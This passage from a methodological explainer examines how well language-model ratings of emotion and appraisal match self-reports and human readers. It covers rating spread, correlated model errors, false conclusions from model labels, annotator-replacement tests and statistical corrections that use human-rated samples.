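| gpt-oss-20B, arousal | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Self-ratings and observers' ratings may have agreed so much better in IEMOCAP because people who watch recordings of themselves see much of what an observer sees. The acting may also explain it, since actors try to make emotions visible. The participants in Li and colleagues' study were in a similar position to the actors, because they were rereading their own posts, which could be almost a year old.

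OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B read only transcripts, so it had no information about whether a speaker sounded excited. But an audio model did no better on arousal in MuSE (0.03). People can sound calm when they feel agitated, so researchers who want to know how agitated someone felt probably need to ask them.

El-Tawil and colleagues also had gpt-oss-20B rate how much each passage mattered to the speaker, from 1 to 5. In MuSE, the model's agreement with speakers on valence was 0.80 for passages rated 5, but close to zero for those rated 1 or 2. They conclude that models can predict self-reported valence well when the subject is personally important. If so, a researcher could decide which texts to leave to a model.

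However, this result could come partly from the spread of the ratings. People probably rate important experiences as either very good or very bad, and a high score is easier to get when the ratings are far apart. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between importance and valence in MuSE (0.01), but that doesn't rule out this explanation, because the very good and very bad experiences would cancel out. Comparing the model's typical errors at each level of importance would show whether it was really more accurate. Also, nobody asked the speakers how important the passages were to them.

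### Which questions need the author's answer?

The right benchmark depends on what the researcher wants to know.

| Research question | Whose judgment to use |
|---|---|
| Does a client's anxiety fall during a course of therapy? | The client's, recorded close to the time |
| Do people who feel guilty blame themselves more than people who feel ashamed? | The author's, for both the emotion and the appraisals |
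| Which feelings do people leave out of their posts? | The author's, with separate answers for what they felt and expressed |
| Do posts that sound angry get more replies? | Readers' |
| Does a company's apology come across as regretful? | Readers' from the audience it was written for |

A model that repeats readers' mistakes about the author could still be accurate on the last two questions, because those mistakes affect how people respond. For the first three, researchers need reports from the authors themselves, and hiring more readers can't replace those reports.

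Some uses need both kinds of judgment. Li and colleagues give the example of an emotional-support chatbot, which has to recognise what the user is expressing and reply in a way the user perceives as supportive. Its developers would need users' own labels to test its recognition and users' reactions to test its replies.

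## Do models reproduce the differences between human appraisers?

A model can match the average of a panel of readers and still miss the differences between them. In the tests so far, models' answers usually varied less than people's, and models predicted poorly which texts or questions people would disagree about.

### The same average with a different spread

Suppose five readers rate how much influence the tenant had over events, and a researcher asks each of three models the same question five times.

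| Rater | Ratings | Average | Variance | Wasserstein distance from the readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five readers | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Model A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Model C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

Models A and B match the readers' average exactly, but their ratings understate how much the readers disagreed. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, captures this difference. The Wasserstein distance is how far a model's ratings would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the readers' ratings. When the two sets have equal numbers of ratings, we can calculate it by sorting both sets and averaging the gaps between paired ratings. For model B, the gaps are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the distance is 0.8.

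Model C has the same Wasserstein distance as model B, but for a different reason. Its ratings vary nearly as much as the readers' ratings but are too high on average. Because the distance combines errors in the average and the variance, careful studies also report the two separately.

### Labels for Reddit comments

Emotion labels have no order, so researchers compare how often people and models choose each one. One measure of the difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers contain every label in the same proportion and 1 when they have no labels in common.

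*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this measure on 2,000 GoEmotions comments. Four models labelled each comment 40 times without examples, at several temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's answers are). The researchers also tested a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions. The last column of the table shows whether a model's answers varied more on comments where the raters' labels varied more.

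| Model | Divergence from the raters | Correlation between the model's and the raters' scatter |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

With correlations of only about 0.2, a researcher can't use these models' hesitation to find the comments that people would dispute.

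Every model's divergence rose as the raters' agreement fell, but this would happen even with a perfect model, because most comments had only three raters. If readers as a whole divide evenly among four emotions, three raters can name at most three of them, and a model that predicted the even split exactly would still have an average divergence of about 0.27. Much of RoBERTa's 0.299 could therefore be noise in the human labels.

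On the comments where all the raters agreed, RoBERTa's divergence was 0.10, while the other four models ranged from 0.31 to 0.56. Those four must have chosen different labels from the raters, because there was no disagreement to reproduce. GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and Llama all overused "disapproval", by 16 to 27 percentage points across the whole sample. RoBERTa had learned the raters' habits from thousands of examples. It may also have been trained on some of the test comments, because Inoshita and colleagues appear to have sampled from the whole corpus.

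The models also matched the raters more closely on some emotions than on others. The share of a model's answers that named gratitude correlated with the share of raters who chose it at 0.63 to 0.76. For realization, the correlations were 0.06 to 0.18.

Inoshita and colleagues then tried to correct the models' answers. Isotonic regression worked best for three of the four models. It uses labelled comments to estimate how often people choose an emotion, given how often the model chooses it. If a model overuses "disapproval", the method reduces that emotion's share. This cut the divergence by 12% to 14% for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude and Llama, but raised Qwen's from 0.453 to 0.471. No correction brought any model's divergence below 0.449. Isotonic regression also can't distinguish between two comments that received identical answers from the model, even if people agree about only one of them.

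Qwen's lead over the other three models is less impressive than it looks. On 2,000 sentences from EmoBank, it again had the smallest error (0.41 points, against 0.51 for GPT-5.4-mini), but its valence ratings correlated less strongly with people's (0.49 against 0.67). Inoshita and colleagues attribute the small error to Qwen's ratings staying near the middle of the scale.

### Spread in appraisal ratings

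*Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* compared repeated model ratings with those of the five readers in crowd-enVENT. The variance error in the table is the average gap between the variance of a model's ratings and that of the readers' ratings.

| Rater | Wasserstein distance | Variance error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 1.392 | 0.883 |
| DeBERTa, trained on event descriptions | 0.773 | 0.837 |
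| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 1.094 | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 1.012 | 0.820 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 1.078 | 0.817 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 0.945 | 0.736 |

The baseline appears to give one fixed rating, so its variance is zero and its variance error should equal the readers' average variance. The figures are consistent with this, since the typical gap of 1.48 points between two of these readers implies a variance of about 0.88. The four language models' variance errors were only 6% to 17% lower than the baseline's.

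No model could have reached zero error, because five readers give only a rough estimate of how much people in general would differ. If ratings followed a bell curve, a model that knew the true variance would still have an error of roughly 0.5. The best model's error was about a third of the way from the fixed rating's error to this minimum.

DeBERTa had the smallest Wasserstein distance because it was much better at predicting the readers' average. But it had the largest variance error of the five models, which made it the least suitable for studying disagreement. A researcher who looked only at the Wasserstein distance might still choose it for that purpose.

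The language models' ratings varied only modestly, and they varied even that much partly because the researchers tuned the temperature to make the ratings as similar as possible to people's. The researchers also tried asking the models to state their confidence in each rating, or to rank the possible ratings from most to least likely. Both methods increased the Wasserstein distance for the two small models they tested.

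On the COVID-19 Reddit posts, the language models' variance errors (0.32 to 0.36) were about the same as the baseline's (0.33). Each post had only two annotators, too few to measure disagreement well.

### Do personas make the ratings more varied?

Another way to vary a model's answers is to give it a persona, a short description of the person it should answer as. *Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* built personas from demographic details and scores on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion. These personas reduced the Wasserstein distance of Qwen2.5 (7B) from 1.078 to 0.958 and its variance error from 0.817 to 0.756. Personality scores alone produced nearly all of the improvement.

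The result for Llama 3.1 (8B) hardly changed (1.094 to 1.086), and its average ratings moved further from the readers'. The paper concludes that personal profiles play a critical role, a strong claim given that only one of the two models clearly benefited.

Qwen's improvement also doesn't show that it imitated the people described in the personas. Each persona changes the prompt, and almost any change to a prompt can make a model's answers vary more. A better test would check whether Qwen's rating with a particular reader's persona is closer to that reader's own rating than to other readers' ratings.

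Sun and colleagues tested personas on the 500 CAREBench stories that five people had read. They used only the four open models, so GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have no scores on this test. The table shows Wasserstein distances from the readers' ratings.

| Model | Repeated sampling | With personas | With written appraisals | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 0.992 | 0.935 | 0.852 | 0.813 |
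| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.978 | 1.087 | 0.837 | 0.981 |
| PsyLLM | 0.908 | 0.960 | 0.763 | 0.818 |
| EmoLLaMA (13B) | 1.245 | 1.246 | 1.227 | 1.255 |

Personas helped only Qwen. The written appraisals (answers to CAREBench's five open questions) helped every model, although EmoLLaMA gained very little. If these answers came from the five readers, as seems likely, they already showed how the readers differed, so the models no longer had to predict it.

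Sun and colleagues also checked whether a model's ratings varied most on the statements that readers disputed most. With repeated sampling, a model's most variable statement was also the readers' most disputed one for 3.4% to 5.4% of the stories, compared with the 4.5% expected from picking one of the 22 statements at random. The best result with any added information was 8.6%.

A ranking of 22 statements by how much five readers disagree isn't very reliable, so another five readers might also score low on this test. Sun and colleagues give no human score for comparison. But the four models scored so close to chance that they can't be relied on to identify which appraisals need several human readers.

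Models that reason at length may do no better. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 set-ups on three tasks. Models predicted human disagreement worse when they used reasoning learned from problems with checkable answers, though asking ordinary chat models to think step by step improved their predictions. Training on checkable answers rewards a model for settling on one correct answer, which could explain the difference.

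### Close to people's averages but more uniform

A model's ratings can closely match average human ratings and still be unusually uniform. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) had five models rate words and images that large groups of people had already rated. Each model rated everything 20 times. For single words, GPT-4o's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust, 0.90 for valence, and 0.79 for arousal.

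In every comparison, a model's ratings of each item varied less across its 20 runs than the human ratings did across participants, even with a prompt to use the full range of the scale. Correlations with average human ratings can't show this, because averaging removes the differences between people.

Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, also found that models agreed with each other more than people did. Three people and three models (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3) judged whether a given emotion was the main tone of a passage from an old book. The models were unanimous on 85.2% of the passages and the people on 62.6%. For sarcasm, the figures were 94.0% and 24.7%. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time, so the readers agreed about sarcasm no more often than they would have by chance.

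Reichman and colleagues chose the passages in a way that raised the models' agreement figure. The same three models had already unanimously accepted half of the passages as examples of the emotion. If the models gave the same answers again, they were unanimous on all of that half and on only about 70% of the rest.

The models' agreement with one another was also a poor sign that people would agree with them. The majority vote of the models matched the majority vote of the people on 58.1% of the passages, when coin tosses would match on 50%. When all three models agreed, the match rose only to 65.8%. All three people agreed on 62.6% of the passages, which implies that two individual readers agreed on about 75%, well above the models' 58.1%. Reichman and colleagues compare the 58.1% with the 62.6% instead, and conclude that the models fall within the range of human variation. That comparison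 is less fair because it is easier for two votes to match than for three people to be unanimous.

### Models draw sharper lines between emotions

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025, revised in 2026 to include newer models) looks at a different kind of variation, in how people appraise situations that evoke the same emotion. For example, someone can feel guilty about something they could have avoided, such as denting a borrowed car, or about something they couldn't, such as missing a funeral because of a cancelled flight.

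The study used 270 short scenarios covering 15 emotions. Participants in the United States read a scenario with its emotion named, imagined themselves in the situation, and rated it on 17 appraisal questions. After quality checks, 41 participants remained, with an average of 3.7 raters per scenario. Eight models answered the same questions.

The researchers treated each scenario as a point defined by its 17 ratings. They used a version of the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart different emotions were and how much the scenarios for one emotion varied. The separation ratio is the distance between emotions divided by the distance within them. It is high when a rater gives similar ratings to scenarios for the same emotion and different ratings to scenarios for different emotions. The table shows six of the eight models.

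| Rater | Distance between emotions | Distance within an emotion | Separation ratio | Ratio with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.51 |
| GPT o4-mini | 5.36 | 2.57 | 2.08 | 1.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.39 | 2.45 | 2.20 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.42 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 1.80 |

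Most of the difference arises because the models rated scenarios within one emotion as much more alike than people did. The newest models had the highest ratios.

Part of the gap is an artefact of having only three or four raters per scenario, because chance differences between raters make people's averages look more scattered. The last column shows the models' ratios after the researchers added a similar amount of noise to the models' ratings. This shrank the gap considerably, but every model still separated the emotions more sharply than people did.

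The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the emotion from the 17 ratings. Its macro-F1 was 0.26 with people's ratings and between 0.63 and 0.80 with the models' (0.52 to 0.69 with added noise). It misclassified 47% of the shame scenarios as guilt with people's ratings and 23% with the models'.

These results show that models underestimate how much guilty situations differ from one another. They don't measure disagreement between individuals, because the study averaged the participants' ratings for each scenario. The CAREBench test concerns how much readers of the same story differ, and a model could reproduce one kind of variation without reproducing the other.

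Changing the prompt did little to make the models more like people. The models still separated the emotions too sharply when the prompt left out the emotion's name. Asking about someone else's experience, as most annotation tasks do, made the separation sharper. Personas based on nationality hardly changed it. Personas based on personality reduced it for all eight models, but the personas that reduced it most also made the ratings less like people's and less consistent with appraisal theory.

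### Why several models aren't several readers

A researcher might hope to replace five readers with five different models. But averaging helps only as far as the raters make different mistakes. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of r, a panel of m raters is worth this many independent ones:

independent raters = m ÷ ( 1 + ( m − 1 ) × r )

With a correlation of 0.4, three raters are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and 32 are equivalent to 2.4. Adding more raters cannot raise this number above 2.5.

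Language models share many of their errors. *Too Categorical to be Human* found that the eight models' appraisal profiles for each emotion were more alike than those of random groups of people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. This was more common between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Too Categorical to be Human* did not find that models from the same family were significantly more alike, so using models from several developers may not be enough to get independent appraisal ratings.

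In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) asked 32 models whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and gave them a similar task about everyday explanations. They compared the share of models choosing each answer with the share of people choosing it. On the three sets of questions, the panel came about as close to the human shares as 2.3, 3.4 and 3.75 randomly chosen human answers would. They estimated that adding more models of the same kind would never bring the panel closer than about 4 human answers would.

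These tasks did not involve emotion, so the exact numbers may not apply to appraisals. When the researchers took a small panel of the most accurate models and replaced one or two with models that made different mistakes, the panel's majority vote became slightly more accurate and its vote shares came somewhat closer to people's.

### Which studies does this harm?

Replacing human raters with models does the most harm to studies of individual differences, because people's ratings don't differ only through carelessness. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, the way a participant's ratings departed from other people's was fairly consistent between two halves of the scenarios they rated (a correlation of 0.66), and it remained so after the researchers allowed for differences in how people use the scale. A psychologist who wants to know whether lonely readers see other people as less in control of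 events needs these consistent differences. Repeated answers from one model vary only at random, and personas add the assumptions about lonely people built into the model.

The same problem affects research on culture. If a researcher asked a model to answer as a Japanese reader and then as an American one, any difference would reflect how the model represents the two countries. All the human participants in *Too Categorical to be Human* lived in the United States, so the paper can't show whether its nationality personas resembled people from those countries.

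Comparisons between groups can also look more certain than they are. Suppose two versions of a message differ by half a point in how threatening people rate them, and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, which a small study could easily miss. If a model's ratings differ by the same half point but have a standard deviation of only 0.4 points, the effect appears three times as large. A researcher who treats 20 runs of the model as 20 participants would probably report a clear effect, but adding runs does not show how much people vary.

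The uniformity of model ratings could also make tests of appraisal theory misleading. If a researcher used model ratings to test whether guilt and shame have different appraisals, the two emotions would look more distinct than they do in people's ratings. The theory would seem strongly supported, partly because model ratings vary less within each emotion than people's do.

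## When can a study use model ratings in place of human ones?

Psychologists usually collect emotion ratings to answer another question, such as whether tweets are angrier than survey reports. A model's ratings can match readers' ratings fairly well and still lead to the wrong answer, because the model's errors may be more common in one group of texts than in the other.

### How often does the choice of model change a conclusion?

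Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 social science datasets, with five to seven prompts per task. They split each dataset into two groups, such as posts with and without a certain keyword, and tested whether a label was more common in one group. They ran 2,361 of these comparisons with human labels and again with each model's labels. A conclusion based on model labels counted as wrong if it differed from the human-based one at the usual 5% significance level.

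The table shows how often conclusions were wrong, averaged over tasks and prompts. The overall risk gives equal weight to comparisons with and without a difference in the human labels.

| Source of labels | Found a false difference | Missed a real difference | Reversed a real difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
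| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of the comparisons where the human labels showed none. A sound test should produce a false difference only about 5% of the time.

A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the comparisons without a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false difference. A high figure is expected, because each task had about 90 combinations. Even if each had only a 5% chance of a false result, independent of the others, at least one would produce a false result 99% of the time. The 26% figure is more worrying, since it applies to an honest researcher who picks one reasonable model and prompt.

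Some of the wrong conclusions come from very small changes in the estimate. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the result counts as a false difference even though the two estimates are almost the same. When Baumann and colleagues compared the estimates directly, GPT-4o's estimate differed significantly from the human-based one in only 45% of its false differences.

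More accurate labels lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. In one task, models labeled whether 11-year-olds writing about their future lives had mentioned being a housewife. Some models reached an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

Baumann and colleagues found that prompt design explained little of the risk once they had allowed for accuracy. Prompts still matter, because a good one can raise accuracy. Anglin and colleagues tested over a thousand prompts and found that model ratings matched those of human coders up to 22% better with the best prompt than with an ineffective one for gratitude, and up to 65% better for concepts that take more interpretation.

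### Reddit comments that all the raters agreed on

One of the 37 tasks used Reddit comments from GoEmotions, with 25 emotions and "neutral" as the possible labels. The overall risk ranged from 30% for Llama 3.1 (70B) to 60% for Llama 3.2 (1B), with GPT-4o at 31%.

Baumann and colleagues kept only comments on which at least three raters had all chosen the same single label. This left 7,276 comments, about an eighth of the corpus. They did this to get reliable human labels, but it also removed the comments people find hardest to judge. A psychologist studying Reddit can't filter comments this way without first paying people to rate them all.

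Models would probably make more errors on the full corpus, but the human labels would also be noisier, so it's unclear how much the risk of a wrong conclusion would rise. The result shows that model labels can lead to wrong conclusions even when the comments are clear.

The same filter also weakens the paper's finding that human agreement on a task doesn't predict the risk. Most tasks with a known agreement score had perfect agreement because the researchers had removed the disputed texts. Only five had lower agreement, which is too few to rule out a relationship.

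### Is the model as good as another reader?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for researchers who want to use a model in place of a hired reader. At least three people and the model rate the same sample of texts. The researcher then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether that person's ratings or the model's are closer to those of the remaining people.

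Suppose a third reader joins the two who judged how much influence the tenant had over events. Readers A, B and C answer 2, 5 and 4, and the model answers 4. The distances in the table are RMSEs.

| Reader left out | Remaining answers | Distance of the left-out reader | Distance of the model | Who is at least as close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2) | 5 and 4 | 2.55 | 0.71 | Model |
| B (5) | 2 and 4 | 2.24 | 1.41 | Model |
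| C (4) | 2 and 5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | Both |

The full test has four steps:

1. For each reader, count the share of texts on which the model is at least as close to the others, and the share on which the reader is. Ties count for both.
2. Subtract an allowance from the reader's share, because model ratings are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues use 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for trained annotators and 20 for experts.
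3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's share is reliably higher than the reduced human share, and adjust for running one test per reader.
4. Count the readers the model has beaten. It passes if it has beaten at least half.

With the 20-point allowance, 50 to 100 texts were usually enough. With the 10-point allowance, most models that could pass needed 100 to 150 texts. Given enough texts, a model can "beat" a crowdworker who is slightly better than it is.

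Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed. None of the datasets asked what emotion a writer felt. In the closest one, experts judged ten aspects of how well chatbots gave emotional support to queer young people. Every model passed on sensitivity, but on four of the other aspects no model passed.

A model that passes matches the other readers about as well as one of them would. It may still share their mistakes about the author. Passing also doesn't show that the model reproduces the differences between readers' ratings, since Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal model for rating scales would always give the readers' average. A model can pass because the readers were careless, so researchers should report how well the readers agreed.

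Crowdworkers often rate only a few texts each, too few for a separate test of each person. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, instead replace one of three human ratings of each text with the model's and check how much agreement falls. They repeat this on many random samples of the texts. The model passes if they can be confident that disagreement rises by less than 10%. For instance, if alpha among people is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60, and the limit is an alpha of about 0.34.

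About 100 texts are often enough for this version, but Omar and colleagues recommend it only when agreement between human raters is at least 0.2. In their simulations, random answers began to pass the test once agreement fell below 0.1. In GoEmotions, agreement on annoyance, nervousness and grief was below 0.2, so a pass on those emotions would mean little. Most CovidET-Appraisals posts have only one annotator, so neither test would work without more human ratings.

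Newer models don't always pass either. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, none of which had annotators judge the emotion in a text. With the best prompt for each model, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of the 17 it could process. On one dataset about chatbot safety, four models passed overall, but three of them failed when compared only with Latinx annotators.

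Passing also doesn't guarantee that a study will reach the right conclusion. Baumann and colleagues compared the first test with their own results on five tasks, none of them about emotion. Models that matched individual annotators better usually led to fewer wrong conclusions, but some that passed still led to many. For example, a model that consistently overrates anger can shift the result for a whole group of texts.

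### Correcting a false difference with human ratings

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether 5,000 tweets or 5,000 survey reports are angrier. Human readers would find anger in 20% of each. The model correctly labels 90% of the angry texts in both collections, but it also wrongly labels as angry 15% of the other tweets and 2.5% of the other survey reports. It therefore labels 30% of the tweets as angry, compared with 20% of the survey reports. Dorn and colleagues found a gap of about this size between GPT-4o-mini's false alarm rates for tweets in two varieties of English.

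The psychologist has people rate 400 random texts from each collection. To keep the arithmetic simple, the samples match the full collections exactly.

| | Tweets | Survey reports |
|---|---|---|
| Angry according to the model, all 5,000 texts | 30% | 20% |
| Angry according to the model, 400 texts | 120 (30%) | 80 (20%) |
| Angry according to people, same 400 texts | 80 (20%) | 80 (20%) |
| Correction | −10 points | 0 |
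| Corrected share | 20% | 20% |

Without the human ratings, the psychologist would report that tweets are angrier by 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of 1.7 points. Rating more tweets with the model would make this false result look more certain. The psychologist would have little reason to suspect the error, since the model rates 86% of the tweets correctly.

The correction is simple:

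corrected share = model's share in all texts + ( people's share − model's share, both in the human-rated sample )

The corrected difference is zero, with a margin of error of about 4.2 points. The margin would be 5.5 points if the psychologist used only the 800 human ratings. The model's ratings help mostly with the survey reports, where they are more accurate. Combined with the 400 human ratings of those reports, they are as precise as about 1,290 human ratings, compared with only about 480 for the tweets.

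The sample that people rate has to include both kinds of text. If the psychologist checked only survey reports, the model would seem to need no correction, and the false 10-point difference would remain. It would also remain if the psychologist checked both kinds but applied the average correction of −5 points to each.

This method is a basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It also works for average appraisal ratings. The method treats the human ratings in the sample as correct, so if readers tend to misjudge authors in the same way as one another, the corrected result will contain their mistake.

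Design-based supervised learning, from Naoki Egami and colleagues, gives each text a corrected value that researchers can use in a regression:

corrected value = model's rating + ( human rating − model's rating ) ÷ chance of selection

Texts that nobody checked keep the model's rating. In the example, each tweet had an 8% chance of being checked. If the model rated a checked tweet as angry (1) and a person didn't (0), the tweet's corrected value is 1 − 1 ÷ 0.08, or −11.5. This value is meaningless as a score for one tweet, but it offsets the average of 11.5 unchecked tweets with the same error for each one found. The method therefore corrects averages and regression results, not individual ratings. It works only if every text has a known, nonzero chance of being checked.

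A third method, confidence-driven inference, has people rate more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong, then adjusts for the uneven sampling.

### Which remedies worked?

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using a small human-labelled sample. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available helped little, and 30% to 38% of comparisons with no real difference still came out significant. Using only 100 human labels lowered that rate to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference lowered it to the expected 5%, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially.

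The corrections missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used model labels.

Correction works better in the invented example, partly because anger was common and the model found most of it. Many of the categories Baumann and colleagues tested were probably much rarer. If an emotion appears in 1% of comments, a sample of 100 will contain about one comment with that emotion, which is too few to estimate the model's errors well.

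Choosing whichever of the 18 models did best on the human-labelled sample lowered the risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. How the researchers picked texts for people to label made little difference.

*From Lexicons to Large Language Models* is more optimistic. It compares language models with word lists and smaller trained models on measures such as empathy and resilience. The language models were at least as accurate as the trained ones, and their accuracy varied less across types of sample and demographic groups. This consistency is an advantage because errors that are similar across groups are less likely to create false differences between them. But the language models' errors may still differ enough between groups to mislead, and a researcher can find that out only by checking a sample from each group.

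### What do human and model ratings cost?

Ruder and colleagues spent about €200 on more than 14,000 GPT-4 outputs, or 1.4 cents each. Troiano and colleagues paid £2,188 for 6,000 human readings of the same texts, or about 36p each. A human reading therefore cost roughly 30 times as much, though these prices are several years old and exclude the researchers' time.

Checking the model is affordable for short texts. At 36p a reading, the 800 human ratings in the anger example would cost about £290, and having one person read all 10,000 texts would cost about £3,650. Long posts take more time. Each post in CovidET-Appraisals took about half an hour to rate, and at that rate, having three people rate 100 posts would take 150 hours in total.

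A study with only a few hundred short texts may as well have people rate all of them. Checking the model would take nearly as many human ratings, and the uncorrected model ratings would add little.

### What if the model changes?

Companies update and withdraw their models, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a study. Ruder and colleagues recorded the exact version of GPT-4 they used (0613), but others can repeat their ratings only while a company offers that version.

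Changing raters partway through a long study is worse, because the effect can look like a change in the people being studied. The British Election Study regularly asks people to name the most important issue facing the country. Its research staff sorted the answers into categories for the first 25 waves, and GPT-4o has done so since wave 26. If an issue suddenly became more common in wave 26, voters might have changed their minds, or GPT-4o might be putting answers in that category that staff would have put elsewhere. Having both staff and GPT-4o sort the answers from a few waves would help to distinguish these explanations.

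Researchers can avoid much of this by keeping a copy of an open model. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, Llama 3.1 (70B) had almost the same overall risk as GPT-4o (32% against 31%). Running a model on a university's own computers also avoids sending private texts to a company, which Ruder and colleagues raise as a concern. If a study has to switch models, the new one needs its own human-rated sample.

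### Can a model replace the person who had the emotion?

Ruder and colleagues argue that a model can replace a reader but not the person who had the emotion. Readers and models both infer the writer's evaluation from the text, whereas the writer reports it. Even an accurate model rating of a tenant's sense of control is a prediction of the tenant's own answer.

Model ratings may be good enough if they accurately predict human ones. Calderon and colleagues note that cognitive scientists already use models to simulate human subjects, and GPT-4's ratings were slightly closer to writers' own ratings than a typical reader's were. Researchers know how GPT-4 compared only because the writers rated their own events, and they would need writers' ratings again to check whether the result held for a new group of people or a new kind of event.

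Model predictions are also a poor test of a theory. A model's training text probably includes a great deal about emotion, including the claim that people who feel guilty blame themselves. If the model rates authors who feel guilty as blaming themselves, its ratings may only reflect that claim. To discover that the claim is wrong for some group of people, a psychologist would have to ask them.

Authors' own reports can be careless or misremembered, which is a good reason to check their answers and ask soon after the event. These errors don't make a model's ratings a better source than the reports, because the model has only the text.

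The case for simulated participants is stronger in preparatory work. Before recruiting anyone, a researcher could use a model to find confusing questions or choose between two versions of a story. A mistake at that stage might waste some time, but the study's conclusions would still be based on people's responses.

Even if models have emotions of their own, we could not infer how this tenant felt from a model's feelings about losing a home.

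### A procedure for using model ratings

1. **Name the job.** Decide whether the model should stand in for one reader, predict a panel's average, predict the author's rating or reproduce the spread of opinion. For the author's rating, collect at least a sample from authors. For the spread, use the stricter version of the test by Omar and colleagues, which a model also fails if it makes the ratings too uniform.

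2. **Have people rate a random sample of the texts you will study.** Sample every group you plan to compare, such as tweets and survey reports, and collect enough examples of rare emotions. Use separate texts to choose the model and prompt, because a prompt will look better than it is on the texts used to select it. Anglin and colleagues recommend the same separation.

3. **Test the model.** If it is replacing a reader, have at least three people rate 100 to 150 of the texts and run one of the two replacement tests. In every case, compare the model's errors between groups, including how often it wrongly detects each emotion. If people barely agree with one another, improve the instructions or reconsider the question before testing the model.

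4. **Correct the result.** Estimate the correction separately for each group, and include the uncertainty from the human sample in the margin of error. Compare the result with one based on the human ratings alone. If the model hardly narrows the margin, leave it out.

5. **Report what you did.** Choose the model, prompt and statistical test before looking at the results, and publish that plan. Give the model's exact version, the date, the settings and every prompt you tried, along with the agreement between the human raters. Show the result before and after correction and with at least one other model. Where privacy allows, release both sets of ratings so that others can check the analysis after the model has gone.
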